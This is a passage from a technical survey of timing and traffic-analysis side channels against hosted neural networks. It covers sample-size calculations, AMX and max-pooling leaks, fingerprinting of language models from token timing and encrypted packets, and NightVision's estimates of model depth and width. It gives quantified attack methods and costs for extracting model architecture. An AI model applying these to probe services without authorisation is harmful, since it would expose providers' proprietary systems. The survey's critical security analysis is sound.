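For an ordinary timing attack, the number of measurements depends on how the gap between two models' running times compares with the jitter. Suppose that the attacker accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally fast models (5% significance) and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real one (90% power). Statisticians have a standard formula for comparing two averages, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives as

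n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of measurements per model, σ is the standard deviation of the jitter and Δ is the gap. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the bell curve and depend on the chosen significance and power. For 5% and 90% they are 1.96 and 1.28, and the square of their sum is about 10.5, a constant that also appears in *The experimental design of postmortem studies*. Doubling it gives

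n ≈ 21 × σ² / Δ²

The number of measurements therefore grows with the square of the jitter, and halving the gap quadruples it.

| Gap between the models | Measurements per model, jitter 1 ms | Measurements per model, jitter 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 71 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 1 ms | 21 | 2,100 |
| 100 µs | 2,100 | 210,000 |
| 10 µs | 210,000 | 21 million |

The 71-millisecond gap is the difference in processor time between the nine-layer and eleven-layer networks of Duddu and colleagues. With 10 milliseconds of jitter the formula gives 0.4, so a single measurement of each model is enough. The formula is only approximate below about 30 measurements, but the difference between two single measurements has a standard deviation of 14 milliseconds, a fifth of the gap. A careful attacker would still take a few more measurements, since one badly delayed packet could mislead. By contrast, 21 million measurements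 at ten per second would take more than three weeks for each model.

A jitter of 10 milliseconds is a cautious assumption. Van Goethem and colleagues measured jitter with a standard deviation of 1.03 milliseconds between Belgium and servers elsewhere in Europe, and 32 milliseconds over Tor, an anonymity network that passed each message through six relays. Even over Tor, five measurements per model would be enough to detect a 71-millisecond gap.

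The formula also overestimates how many measurements an attacker needs, because it assumes that the attacker uses the average, which is noisier than a low percentile. With 1.03 milliseconds of jitter, it gives about 223,000 measurements to detect a gap of 10 µs and 8,900 to detect 50 µs. Van Goethem and colleagues needed 23,220 and 333, although they too chose the best percentiles with hindsight and required 95% accuracy, a slightly different standard. An attacker who has already profiled a reference model very precisely needs about half as many measurements, because only the victim's times are noisy.

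Jitter is therefore a minor obstacle to learning about architecture, where the timing gaps are often a millisecond or more. The gaps can be smaller on fast hardware. On a powerful GPU, the slowest 150-channel layer that Barba Roque and Cruz timed took 0.69 milliseconds. By the formula, an attacker would need about 4,400 measurements to detect one such layer with 10 milliseconds of jitter, or about 47 with 1.03 milliseconds. Most API customers could afford either number.

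### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Taking more measurements only reduces errors that vary randomly around zero. An error that shifts every measurement in the same direction remains no matter how many queries the attacker sends, and timings of hosted models are subject to several such errors.

The most basic problem is that the attacker may not know which processor the network runs on. On the machine Duddu and colleagues used, an eleven-layer network took 107 milliseconds and a nine-layer network took about 36. The eleven-layer network would also take about 36 milliseconds on a processor three times as fast, so the attacker could not distinguish the two cases even with perfect timing measurements. The attacker might get around this by timing a public model that the same company hosts, provided that it runs on the same type of machine.

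Other customers' requests also affect the measured time. Crosby and colleagues tested a heavily loaded web server and found that, after 1,000 measurements, the load added only about a microsecond of noise. But their server was sending a small file, which takes little work, while a neural network can occupy a whole processor for many milliseconds. If a request arrives at a random moment during someone else's 36-millisecond inference, it waits 18 milliseconds on average before its own begins. Using low percentiles helps because the fastest responses are likely to come from requests that didn't have to wait, but it helps less at a busy service, where there is nearly always a queue.

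Delays from batching are harder to filter out. A GPU can process several inputs together in much less time than one after another, so services often batch requests from different customers. Each customer then waits for the batch to fill or a time limit to pass, and then for the whole batch to finish. If the service always waits a few milliseconds for more requests, even the fastest answers include that delay.

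Batch size can also change which hardware runs a model. *GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) examined ggml, a software library for running models, which uses the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors only when a batch contains more than one input. The same model could therefore run on different circuits depending on whether another user's request arrived at the same time.

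Caching can make a model look faster than it is. A service that has stored the answer to a repeated query can return it without running the model, so an attacker who sends the same input 2,000 times may be timing the retrieval of the stored answer. Sending a new input each time avoids this. Some software also reuses partial results or a prepared session between requests, and Kalyanapu and colleagues list several libraries in which this reuse changes the running time.

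Large services also spread requests over many machines, which may have different chips. The measurements then form several clusters, and a low percentile reflects the fastest machine, which may not be the kind the attacker profiled. Crosby and colleagues describe a similar problem on the network itself. When messages start taking a different route, every response time shifts, and the attacker has to measure the shift to combine data from before and after it.

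Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef observe that timing attacks have generally become harder, because faster processors leave smaller differences to detect and more complex systems make consistent measurements difficult to collect. The second problem is more serious for an attacker trying to extract an architecture. The timing differences are often still large enough to measure, but it is unclear how much of a response time is due to the model.

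### Smaller differences that depend on the data

The response-time model treats t_proc as fixed for a given network. In practice it varies slightly with the values the network handles, because some software and processors compute faster on certain numbers. These variations reveal information about inputs, weights or the path an input takes through the network. They are usually much smaller than the differences between architectures, and the researchers who have exploited them against neural networks did so on the victim's own machine.

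Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, found such a variation in how PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, does max pooling. PyTorch's processor code went through each block of a map one value at a time, replacing the stored maximum and its position whenever it met a larger value. It made nine replacements if the values in a 3 × 3 block were in ascending order, but only one if they were in descending order. Pictures of different things produce different maps, so the time depended on what was in the picture.

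Shukla and colleagues tested a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared its typical running times on the ten classes, pair by pair. On an Intel server processor, one class was consistently slower than the other in 43 of the 45 pairs. The running times of the two max-pooling layers alone distinguished the classes in 45 and 44 pairs. When average pooling, which does not search for a maximum, replaced max pooling, the pooling layers' times distinguished fewer than half the pairs.

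They then trained a second network to identify the class from the timings, and it was right 99.35% of the time. After they rewrote the pooling code to do the same work for every value, the second network's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, which strongly supports their explanation.

An attacker would struggle to reproduce that accuracy on a single private picture. Shukla and colleagues describe basing each prediction on 100 pictures of the same class, each timed 500 times, for 50,000 timings in all. They present the victim as a cloud customer, but their attacker shares a server with the victim. They ran their timer inside the model's own code and sent nothing over a network.

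Two other leaks involve Intel's matrix unit, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX multiplies faster when more of the values are zero. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 processor cycles on average when none of the values were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. This difference can expose which of a network's weights are zero (its sparsity).

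In this attack, the attacker sends a random input in which some elements are zero, then a second input with the zeros and non-zeros exchanged. A non-zero element takes extra time only if it is multiplied by a non-zero weight, so the slower input probably has more non-zero elements at positions with non-zero weights. The attacker keeps the slower input if the difference is large enough, and counts how often each position is non-zero across the kept inputs. Positions with non-zero weights gradually stand out because their counts are higher.

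In 50 minutes, Dizani and colleagues correctly identified which of the 64 weights in a single-layer neural network were zero. They did not recover the values of the non-zero weights. The attacker was an ordinary program on the same server as the victim, possibly on a different processor core. It sent inputs through the model's inference interface without crossing a computer network.

Measuring the same signal across a network would be far more difficult. Even the difference between all zeros and no zeros, about 15,000 cycles, is only 7.6 µs at 2 GHz. By the sample-size formula, detecting it with 10 milliseconds of jitter would take about 36 million measurements per case, and the attack depends on much smaller differences.

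The AMX unit also switches off in stages when idle, and waking it takes time. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that one multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit was in use a moment ago and up to 20,000 if it has been idle for a long time. In their attack, GateBleed, the attacker times its own AMX instruction straight after the model's turn on the processor, without timing the model itself. If the instruction runs fast, the model used AMX recently.

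Running time can reveal which part of a neural network handled an input, though not the weights. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each input to one of several sub-networks. They always identified the chosen sub-network when the sub-networks differed by at least eight layers. They were right 82% of the time when the difference was four layers, and did no better than guessing when it was two.

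In another test, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (*GATEBLEED*) judged with 81% accuracy whether an input had been in a model's training data. The model could stop early when it was confident, which happens more often with familiar inputs. In a later summary, they call their results for expert choice and training data upper bounds. They also state that the attacker "shares a CPU core with the inference process", a stricter condition than sharing a server.

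Kalyanapu and colleagues ran one experiment over a real network, but it did not target a neural network's secrets. They combined the AMX delay with Spectre, a known processor flaw, to read the server's memory from a desktop computer one network hop away. They recovered one bit every 15 seconds while the network carried tens of terabytes of other traffic a day. An earlier version of the attack, which relied on a delay of about 150 cycles in a different part of the processor, failed on the same network even with 1,000 trials per bit.

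With jitter of about 30,000 cycles on that network, the sample-size formula gives about 47 measurements per case to detect a 20,000-cycle delay and 840,000 to detect a 150-cycle delay.

Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that a remote attacker could also exploit the AMX delay in hosted models by timing their responses. The only architectural feature they list among the things that might leak is layer type, since convolutional and fully connected layers can use the AMX unit differently. They did not test this attack locally or over a network.

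## Can timing identify which known model a service runs?

An attacker who only has to pick from a list of known models needs far less information than one who has to reconstruct an unknown network. Picking one of 27 models takes about five yes-or-no answers (log₂ 27 is 4.75). When Duddu and colleagues searched for a substitute with eight convolutional layers, there were 1.7 million possible designs, and picking the right one would take 21 such answers.

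The attacker also doesn't need to know how running time depends on structure, because a profile recorded from a real copy of VGG-16 already reflects everything that affects the time. Two networks that take equally long can be confused only if both are on the list. A correct match reveals much more than a depth estimate, because the type, order and size of every layer in VGG-16 are public. Even for depth, the best regressor of Duddu and colleagues was typically off by about two layers.

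But the answer always comes from the list, so it is wrong whenever the target's architecture is missing. For image classifiers, a list of public networks often includes it, because many companies rely on transfer learning. They take a public network already trained on a large collection of photographs and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own pictures. This changes the weights but leaves the architecture almost unchanged.

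### Image classifiers behind an API

In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) tested whether a customer could find out which public network a service had fine-tuned. They took 25 convolutional networks from the PyTorch library and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The list included several sizes of the same design, such as VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10 fifteen times, producing copies with the same architecture but different weights. They used ten copies of each network for profiling and five as targets, for a total of 135 targets. The attacker could send images, read the five most likely labels with their probabilities, and time the answers.

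Shukla and colleagues began the attack by timing ten queries to each profiling copy, or 100 per architecture, and kept only the shortest and longest times. They then timed ten queries to the target and shortlisted every architecture whose range contained the target's time. The shortlist included the true architecture for 133 of the 135 targets (98.5%). The two misses were a VGG-16 and a ShuffleNet V2.

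The 98.5% figure shows that conditions were stable and that fine-tuning hardly changed the networks' speed, but not that the times of different networks were far apart. If the target runs under the same conditions as the profiled copies, a new measurement is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the 100 earlier ones. Only the first and last places lie outside the range of the earlier measurements, so the new one falls inside it 98.0% of the time, whatever the network.

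A shortlist is more useful the shorter it is, but Shukla and colleagues do not report its typical length. In their larger set of timings, with 10,000 per network, the ranges of up to six networks overlapped: ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG-11, VGG-13, Inception v3 and a version of ResNeXt-101. The layer counts in these names range from 11 to 101, so running time was a poor guide to depth within the group. Shukla and colleagues conclude that inference time alone cannot separate the 27 networks.

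The attacker uses adversarial images to choose among the networks that remain. Networks fooled by the same image can make different mistakes, so one may classify an altered cat as a dog and another as a frog. Shukla and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images and recorded how every profiled copy classified each of them. Copies of the same network often disagreed, so the researchers averaged the probabilities over the ten copies of each architecture. They scored each image by adding up the distances between the averages for every pair of shortlisted architectures, and kept the five images with the highest scores. The attacker sends these five to the target. Each image counts as a vote for the architecture whose average is closest to the target's answer, and the attacker picks the architecture with the most votes.

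Over repeated runs, the attack identified 88.8% of the targets on average and 92.6% in the best run, compared with 3.7% for guessing. The errors were concentrated in a few networks. In the published breakdown, the attack was right all five times for 24 architectures and four times out of five for Wide ResNet-101-2. Since the best run got only 125 targets right, the attack recognised the other two architectures at most once in ten attempts combined.

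The ten timing queries and five images add up to 15 queries, and Shukla and colleagues say their attack needs fewer than 20. They say an earlier method that studies only a model's answers needs at least 100. Using fewer queries helps the attacker because services limit how many requests a customer can send and may suspend accounts that send suspiciously many. But the published results don't show how accurate five images would have been without the shortlist, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from timing.

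The conditions were also easy for the attacker. The models ran behind Flask, a Python tool for building web APIs, so the measured times included some web software. But Shukla and colleagues ran all their experiments on one Intel Xeon server, where they knew the processor and didn't have to wait for other customers' requests. The shortlisting rule works poorly when these conditions change. A single long delay during profiling can widen a network's range enough to include the times of many slower networks. If the service uses a faster processor than the attacker did, the true network can drop off the shortlist. As in the attack by Duddu and colleagues, the attacker would also need new profiles for each kind of picture.

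### Language models, timed token by token

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model's layers. Services usually stream tokens to the customer as the model produces them, so a single answer can contain hundreds of short delays. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used these inter-token times to identify models.

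The researchers first tested 16 small open models of one to nine billion parameters, all running on the same RTX 4090 graphics card. They recorded the times on the machine itself, then from another computer on the local network, and then from Sweden while the models ran in Qatar. The table gives the average gap and its standard deviation, in milliseconds, for six of the models. For the two networks, the gaps are between data packets.

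| Model | Same machine | Local network | Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 6.2 ± 0.6 | 6.4 ± 5.0 | 125 ± 187 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 6.3 ± 0.6 | 6.6 ± 5.5 | 115 ± 187 |
| Granite 3 mixture-of-experts, 3 billion | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 7.5 ± 5.4 | 131 ± 201 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 8.7 ± 5.4 | 115 ± 159 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

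Measured on the machine itself, the times between tokens were steady, and larger models in the same family took longer per token. Size was a weaker guide across families. The Granite model was slower than Llama 2 even though it has fewer than half the parameters. Hardware affected the times more than model size or family did. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the models on an ordinary processor, the times between tokens grew roughly tenfold, to between 20 and 140 milliseconds.

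The local network barely changed the average gaps but made individual gaps about ten times as variable. An attacker can compensate by measuring more gaps. The average gaps for Llama 2 and Mistral differed by 0.18 milliseconds over the network, and by the sample-size formula they would need about 18,000 gaps from each model to tell the two apart. A few dozen long answers would supply that many.

Between Qatar and Sweden, the models' order by speed changed, and Ministral appeared faster than Llama 2. The average gap between arrivals was 13 to 21 times as long as on the machine itself. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute this to network conditions, but delay alone can't explain it. If a model produces a token every 3 milliseconds and the network only delays each one, tokens still arrive every 3 milliseconds on average. Software along the route, which included a Cloudflare tunnel, more likely packed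 many tokens into each packet. This would fit the similar increases, between 17- and 21-fold, for every model except Ministral. If so, the attacker was timing packets of perhaps 20 tokens and could no longer measure the delays between individual tokens.

Simple comparisons of average times no longer worked over this route. A neural network trained on the raw packet times and sizes also failed, because it memorised its training data. Alhazbi and colleagues did better by calculating 36 features from each half-second of traffic, including the average gap between packets, the irregularity of the gaps, and the correlation between packet size and timing. Their classifier classified about 13 seconds of traffic at a time. Most of the 16 models had an F1 score above 0.85. F1 falls when the classifier misses a model or wrongly names it, and a perfect score is 1. The Phi models scored only about 0.6–0.7,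 and the classifier often confused Phi 3 with Phi 3.5, which have the same number of parameters.

Alhazbi and colleagues then tested ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through the companies' websites, with about 50 minutes of training traffic for each. They report average F1 scores of 85% on traffic from a different day, 74% when they trained the classifier in Qatar and tested it in Sweden, and 71% when the traffic passed through a virtual private network, which encrypts and reroutes it. Most mistakes were between models from the same company, so the classifier may have partly recognised each company's servers, as they acknowledge.

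Even correctly identifying a commercial model doesn't reveal its architecture. If a classifier labels a model GPT-4o, the attacker learns only the name, because OpenAI has not published the design. The method is better suited to the use Alhazbi and colleagues intended, in which a customer checks whether a reseller that advertises its own advanced model is secretly passing prompts to another company's.

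### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network, such as an internet provider, can attempt the same identification without being a customer. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but the eavesdropper can still record the timing, size and direction of each packet. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how well such an eavesdropper could identify the model. They sent 60 prompts, ranging from code generation to mathematical reasoning, to ten open language models 100 times each, recording 60,000 exchanges.

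From each exchange they calculated 168 features and trained a random forest to name the model. They tested it only on prompts absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by remembering the answers to particular prompts. Their main reported accuracy is 97.7%. To compare groups of features, they used one exchange per model and prompt and trained two new classifiers for each row below, one on that group alone and one on all the other features. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

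| Feature group | Number of features | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 168 | 95.7% | – |
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Ordering | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

A burst is an unbroken run of packets in the same direction, and the burst features describe the number, size, duration and spacing of bursts. These features alone did nearly as well as all 168 features. Timing features alone identified the correct model about two times in three, which is far better than guessing but too unreliable to name a model from one answer. Removing the timing features did not reduce accuracy, partly because the burst features also include timing.

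In a separate analysis of the response traffic, Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that burst sizes supplied 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten models, while the gaps between packets supplied 1.68. The size of a model's smallest burst barely varied between answers and took eight different values across the ten models, so it alone came close to identifying the model. Pouryousef and colleagues think the serving software may be adding model-dependent records to the stream. One possibility is the model's name, which common streaming formats repeat in every message, so a longer name makes a longer message. If that is the cause, much of the accuracy comes from the message format rather than from how the models compute.

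Pouryousef and colleagues also collected their traffic under favourable conditions. Although the paper's title refers to cloud services, they downloaded the models and ran them on their own server with two H100 graphics cards. They recorded the packets at the client-facing connection, the earliest point where an eavesdropper could see them. An internet provider further along the route would see more jitter and possibly packets repacked by other software, as probably happened between Qatar and Sweden.

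A customer can also read a service's answers, which can be better evidence than their timing. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) identified 25 language models with 99.0% accuracy by asking ten multiple-choice questions with no right answer. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, for instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red all 20 times and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time. Traffic fingerprints are therefore most useful to someone who can't read the answers, or who suspects that an intermediary is altering them.

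### One architecture, two fingerprints

Two of the ten models that Pouryousef and colleagues tested have the same architecture. Qwen3-14B-Base has about 14 billion parameters, and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B is that model after further training on scientific reasoning. On the same hardware and software, each token should therefore take about as long to compute with either model. The classifier still recognised the base model every time and the further-trained model 96.7% of the time. The two models it confused most often were Phi-4-Mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which have different architectures.

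Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint belongs to the whole serving system, including the architecture, the further training, the way the model splits text into tokens and the software that streams the answer. Further training changes what a model writes, and so the length and layout of its answers. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 75.0% when the temperature was 0.3 instead of the value used in training, even though temperature doesn't alter the number of layers each token passes through.

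This makes traffic features good for recognising a particular deployed model but weak evidence about its architecture. If a company fine-tunes Qwen3-14B on its own data and the new model's answers are unlike the original's, the closest match on the eavesdropper's list may have a completely different architecture. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test this, because they tested on the same models they had used for training. Shukla and colleagues did, using five fine-tuned copies that they had left out of the profiling. Their method had an advantage, since an image classifier does nearly the same work for every picture and fine-tuning doesn't change that.

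Timing features alone might follow the architecture more closely, because the time per token depends mostly on the layers and the hardware. A classifier that uses only timing would support this if it confused the two Qwen models but still separated them from the rest. The published recognition rates for the pair come from the full classifier, so they don't test this.

### When the model is not on the list

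Shukla, Alhazbi, Pouryousef and their colleagues all tested their classifiers only on models from the classifier's list of candidates. Accuracy in such a closed-list test depends on the list's length. When Pouryousef and colleagues extended theirs from five models to 20, accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 92.2%, so the error rate rose about fivefold. Accuracy with an older set of 35 features fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. Twenty models are a tiny fraction of those on Hugging Face, and many of the others are fine-tuned versions of one another.

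In *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models acted as agents, carrying out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through a web browser. A script in the page recorded each click, scroll and keypress with its time, and a classifier used this record to identify the model. The most informative features were timings, such as the variability of the pauses and the delay before the first action. Identification was also harder here when there were more candidate models. On one set of tasks, the F1 score fell from 0.97 with two models to 0.78 with all 14.

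Lugoloobi and colleagues then left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether the classifier could tell that the omitted model's sessions came from none of the others. They scored this by the chance that a random session from the unlisted model looks more unfamiliar than a random session from a listed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, was the easiest to identify when it was listed, with an F1 score of 96.1%, but when it was left out it scored only 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets of tasks. On those three sets, the classifier was slightly more confident about Seed-2.0-Lite's sessions than about sessions from listed models, so a high F1 score for a listed model doesn't show that the classifier would recognize it as unfamiliar if it were unlisted.

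A classifier can fail to identify even a model it was trained on if the harness, the program that lets the model operate a browser, changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models with two different harnesses. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing gives about 0.17. Changing the software that runs the model lowered the score much less. In a test with three models, a classifier trained on one such program and tested on another still scored about 0.83.

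One remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these" when its confidence is low. *FLINT* (2026) tried this for attacks that recognise types of neural network from the radio traffic of devices training a model together over a 5G network. It set the confidence threshold so that about 90% of known examples would pass. The classifier sorted the known examples that passed well, with an F1 score of 0.909, but it let through too many unknown examples for the threshold to be reliable. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a method that compares the text of answers, instead accepts the best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second-best, because some models get high similarity scores with almost everything.

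A service's answers seem to identify its model better than its timing does. With 20 models on the list and five off it, Yan and colleagues used answers to identify 94.7% of the listed models and recognize 89.9% of the unlisted ones as unlisted. How often the method names the wrong model depends on how many services run unlisted models. About one in ten of the names it produced would be wrong if half of all services ran unlisted models, rising to about half if nine in ten did.

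## What can timing reveal about a language model behind an API?

If a model's design is unpublished, an attacker has to estimate its architecture. NightVision, by Ellis and colleagues, estimates it from the model's answers and the time the model takes to process long prompts. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used timing more narrowly and found evidence of one structural feature of a model that OpenAI sells.

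### Prefill and decode

Almost all language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. A transformer represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden dimension. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, uses the keys to compare the tokens with one another, and mixes their values according to the result. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

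The model answers a prompt in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that each pass through the layers computes them only for the newest token.

*Mirage* (2026), a paper on defending against timing attacks, splits a customer's wait in the same way. The time to first token is mostly queueing and prefill, and the gaps between tokens depend on decode speed. An answer of 100 tokens therefore takes one time to first token plus 99 gaps. If the customer limits the answer to one token, the whole response time is the time to first token. According to Gu and colleagues, most if not all commercial APIs allow such a limit.

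When a prompt is long, prefill takes up a large share of the time to the first token. In *Where the Savings Go*, a paper on timing leaks between customers, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that skipping the prefill of 1,024 tokens on an L40S, a mid-range data-centre GPU, made later answers arrive 68–69 milliseconds sooner. At that rate, a 16,000-token prompt would take about a second to prefill, so 10 milliseconds of network jitter would hardly matter.

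### How prefill time grows with depth and width

Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, timed language models that differed only in their number of layers and found that latency rose linearly with depth, as it does for image classifiers. Hidden dimension affected latency only in the larger models. Models with the same number of parameters differed in latency by a factor of up to 3.5, depending on their shape.

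Those tests used 128-token prompts and 256-token answers, so they mostly measured decode, which gives the GPU little work per pass. A long prompt gives it enough work that width matters too. In each layer, attention compares the prompt's ℓ tokens with one another, which takes work proportional to ℓ² × d. The rest of the layer processes each token separately and takes work roughly proportional to ℓ × d². Doubling the prompt quadruples the attention work but only doubles the rest, so attention dominates once the prompt is long enough. Ellis and colleagues therefore model the response time as

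T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

Here L is the number of layers, α covers delays that do not depend on the prompt, and β converts the amount of work into seconds.

A prompt may have to be very long before attention takes as much time as everything else. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, Ellis and colleagues estimate that length at about 16,000 tokens. They timed prompts of up to about twice that length, where the other work should still take a third of the total time. The equation leaves that work out, which is one source of error.

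### The width comes from the answers

To use the timings, NightVision first needs the hidden dimension, which it gets from the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues had found this dimension by counting independent lists of token scores, using API features that most providers have since restricted. Ellis and colleagues assume that the API returns only the chosen token and its log probability.

To learn the probability of a different token, the attacker has to resend the prompt until the model samples that token. NightVision makes different tokens more likely to appear by using prompts of five random characters, drawn from sources such as Arabic, Braille and emoji. These prompts give little indication of what should follow, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens. For one such prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability, compared with 95% for a more predictable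 prompt. Raising the temperature to 2 reduced that share from 68% to 14%.

The attacker sends 20,000 of these prompts up to a million times each, then arranges the log probabilities in a table with one row per prompt and one column per token. Discarding the rows and columns with the most gaps leaves a complete table. If this table is large enough, it has about *d* independent rows. However, models round their scores to about three decimal digits, so the rows are never exactly dependent. NightVision therefore estimates *d* from the point where the table's structure fades into rounding noise, and rounds the estimate up to a multiple of 128.

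Across 32 open models, the estimate was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the maximum number of samples was too few, so the method searched for the hidden dimension between 1,655 and 3,077, below the true value of 4,096.

This phase accounts for nearly all of the attack's cost. It takes up to 20 billion requests and about 800 billion tokens. Sending that many requests at 1,000 per second would take more than seven months. The chat models that Gu and colleagues tested in 2024 cost between $0.05 and $0.25 per million prompt tokens, so the bill would be between $40,000 and $200,000.

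### The depth comes from the clock

The timing phase takes far fewer resources. Ellis and colleagues chose 24 prompt lengths for each model and sent 100 requests at each length, asking for one token each time. They measured response times on the client's side and subtracted the time for a one-token prompt. This removes any delay that is the same for short and long prompts, including the messages' average travel time. They then discarded the extreme measurements, averaged the rest and dropped the prompts that were too short for attention to dominate the processing time.

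They fitted a single β and a single α using open models with known depth and width. β depends on the GPU, the efficiency of the software, the number format and how many processors share the work, so the attacker has to rescale the fitted value for a different setup. With β, α and the estimated width, the attacker can solve the equation for L.

The parameter count follows from the depth and width if the attacker assumes that the model resembles Meta's Llama models. With V as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the formula is roughly

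P ≈ 2 × V × d + 13 × L × d²

The first term counts the weights that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. The 13 is the sum of 2.5 for attention and 10.5 for the feed-forward part, both based on the default proportions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula correctly gives 8.03 billion parameters.

Timing reveals only the product of the model's depth L and width *d*. An attacker can get *d* from the model's outputs and divide the product by it to find L. For Llama 3.1 8B, the product is 131,072. The table shows the depth and parameter count that an attacker with perfect timing would calculate from different estimates of the width.

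| Estimated hidden dimension | Calculated depth | Calculated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 64 | 4.0 billion |
| 3,072 | 43 | 6.0 billion |
| 4,096 (correct) | 32 | 8.0 billion |
| 5,120 | 26 | 10.0 billion |

Underestimating the width makes the model look deeper and smaller than it is. If the width is estimated at 3,072, near the top of the range that NightVision searched for this model, the estimated depth is a third too high.

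### How accurate were the estimates?

Ellis and colleagues report two sets of average errors, which do not agree well.

| Test | Hidden dimension | Depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each phase judged separately | 23% | about 53% | about 53% |
| Estimated width used for the later steps, about 800 billion tokens | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% |

The depth and parameter errors in the first row are for models with at least three billion parameters and assume an accurate width. The depth error is smaller in the second row, even though an imperfect width should make the depth estimate worse. This may be because the two tests cover different sets of models, or because the errors partly cancel.

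Some results were much better than the average. For Qwen2.5-7B, the depth estimate was off by about 16% and the parameter count by 14%. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 35% and 30%. Using more tokens for timing barely improved the estimates for the larger models, so the errors come mainly from the equation, not from noise.

These averages are weak evidence that timing improves much on a sensible guess. The 19 test models with at least three billion parameters have between 16 and 48 layers, and most have between 28 and 40. Guessing "32 layers" every time would have given an average error of 17%, and guessing "seven billion parameters" every time would have given an average error of 50%. A fixed guess would fail for a model far outside this range, such as a very large commercial one, but Ellis and colleagues did not test the equation on such models. The largest models they tested had about eight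 billion parameters, apart from two 30-billion-parameter models that use only about a tenth of their parameters for each token.

For models with fewer than three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were often off by more than 100%. Ellis and colleagues think that prefill no longer dominates the response time in such small models. Two larger models from IBM's Granite family also gave poor results because they accept at most 4,096 tokens. By the crossover formula, attention in the eight-billion-parameter model would take half the time only once the prompt reached about 14,600 tokens.

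The relation also breaks for the Qwen 3.5 models, in which some layers replace ordinary attention with a method whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square. These layers contribute little to the signal, so attackers underestimate the models' depth unless they fit a separate β for the family. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family first, but leave that to future work.

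Even exact values for depth and width would not always give the right parameter count. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feed-forward layers are wider than the formula's default, so the formula gives 5.8 billion parameters instead of the true 7.6 billion. Ellis and colleagues used each model's own proportions when these were available, but an attacker would not know them for a secret model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

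The formula's estimate of total parameters is least accurate for mixture-of-experts models, because prefill time depends on the parameters each token uses, not on all the parameters the model stores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters but uses about 3.4 billion per token. With the correct depth and width and the default proportions, the formula gives 3.2 billion, close to the number in use but about a tenth of the total.

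The width estimate worked better for these models than for ordinary ones, with an average error of 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest this is because each answer depends on fewer parameters, so fewer samples are enough. Although their figures include some mixture-of-experts models, they say they have not tested the timing of deployed ones.

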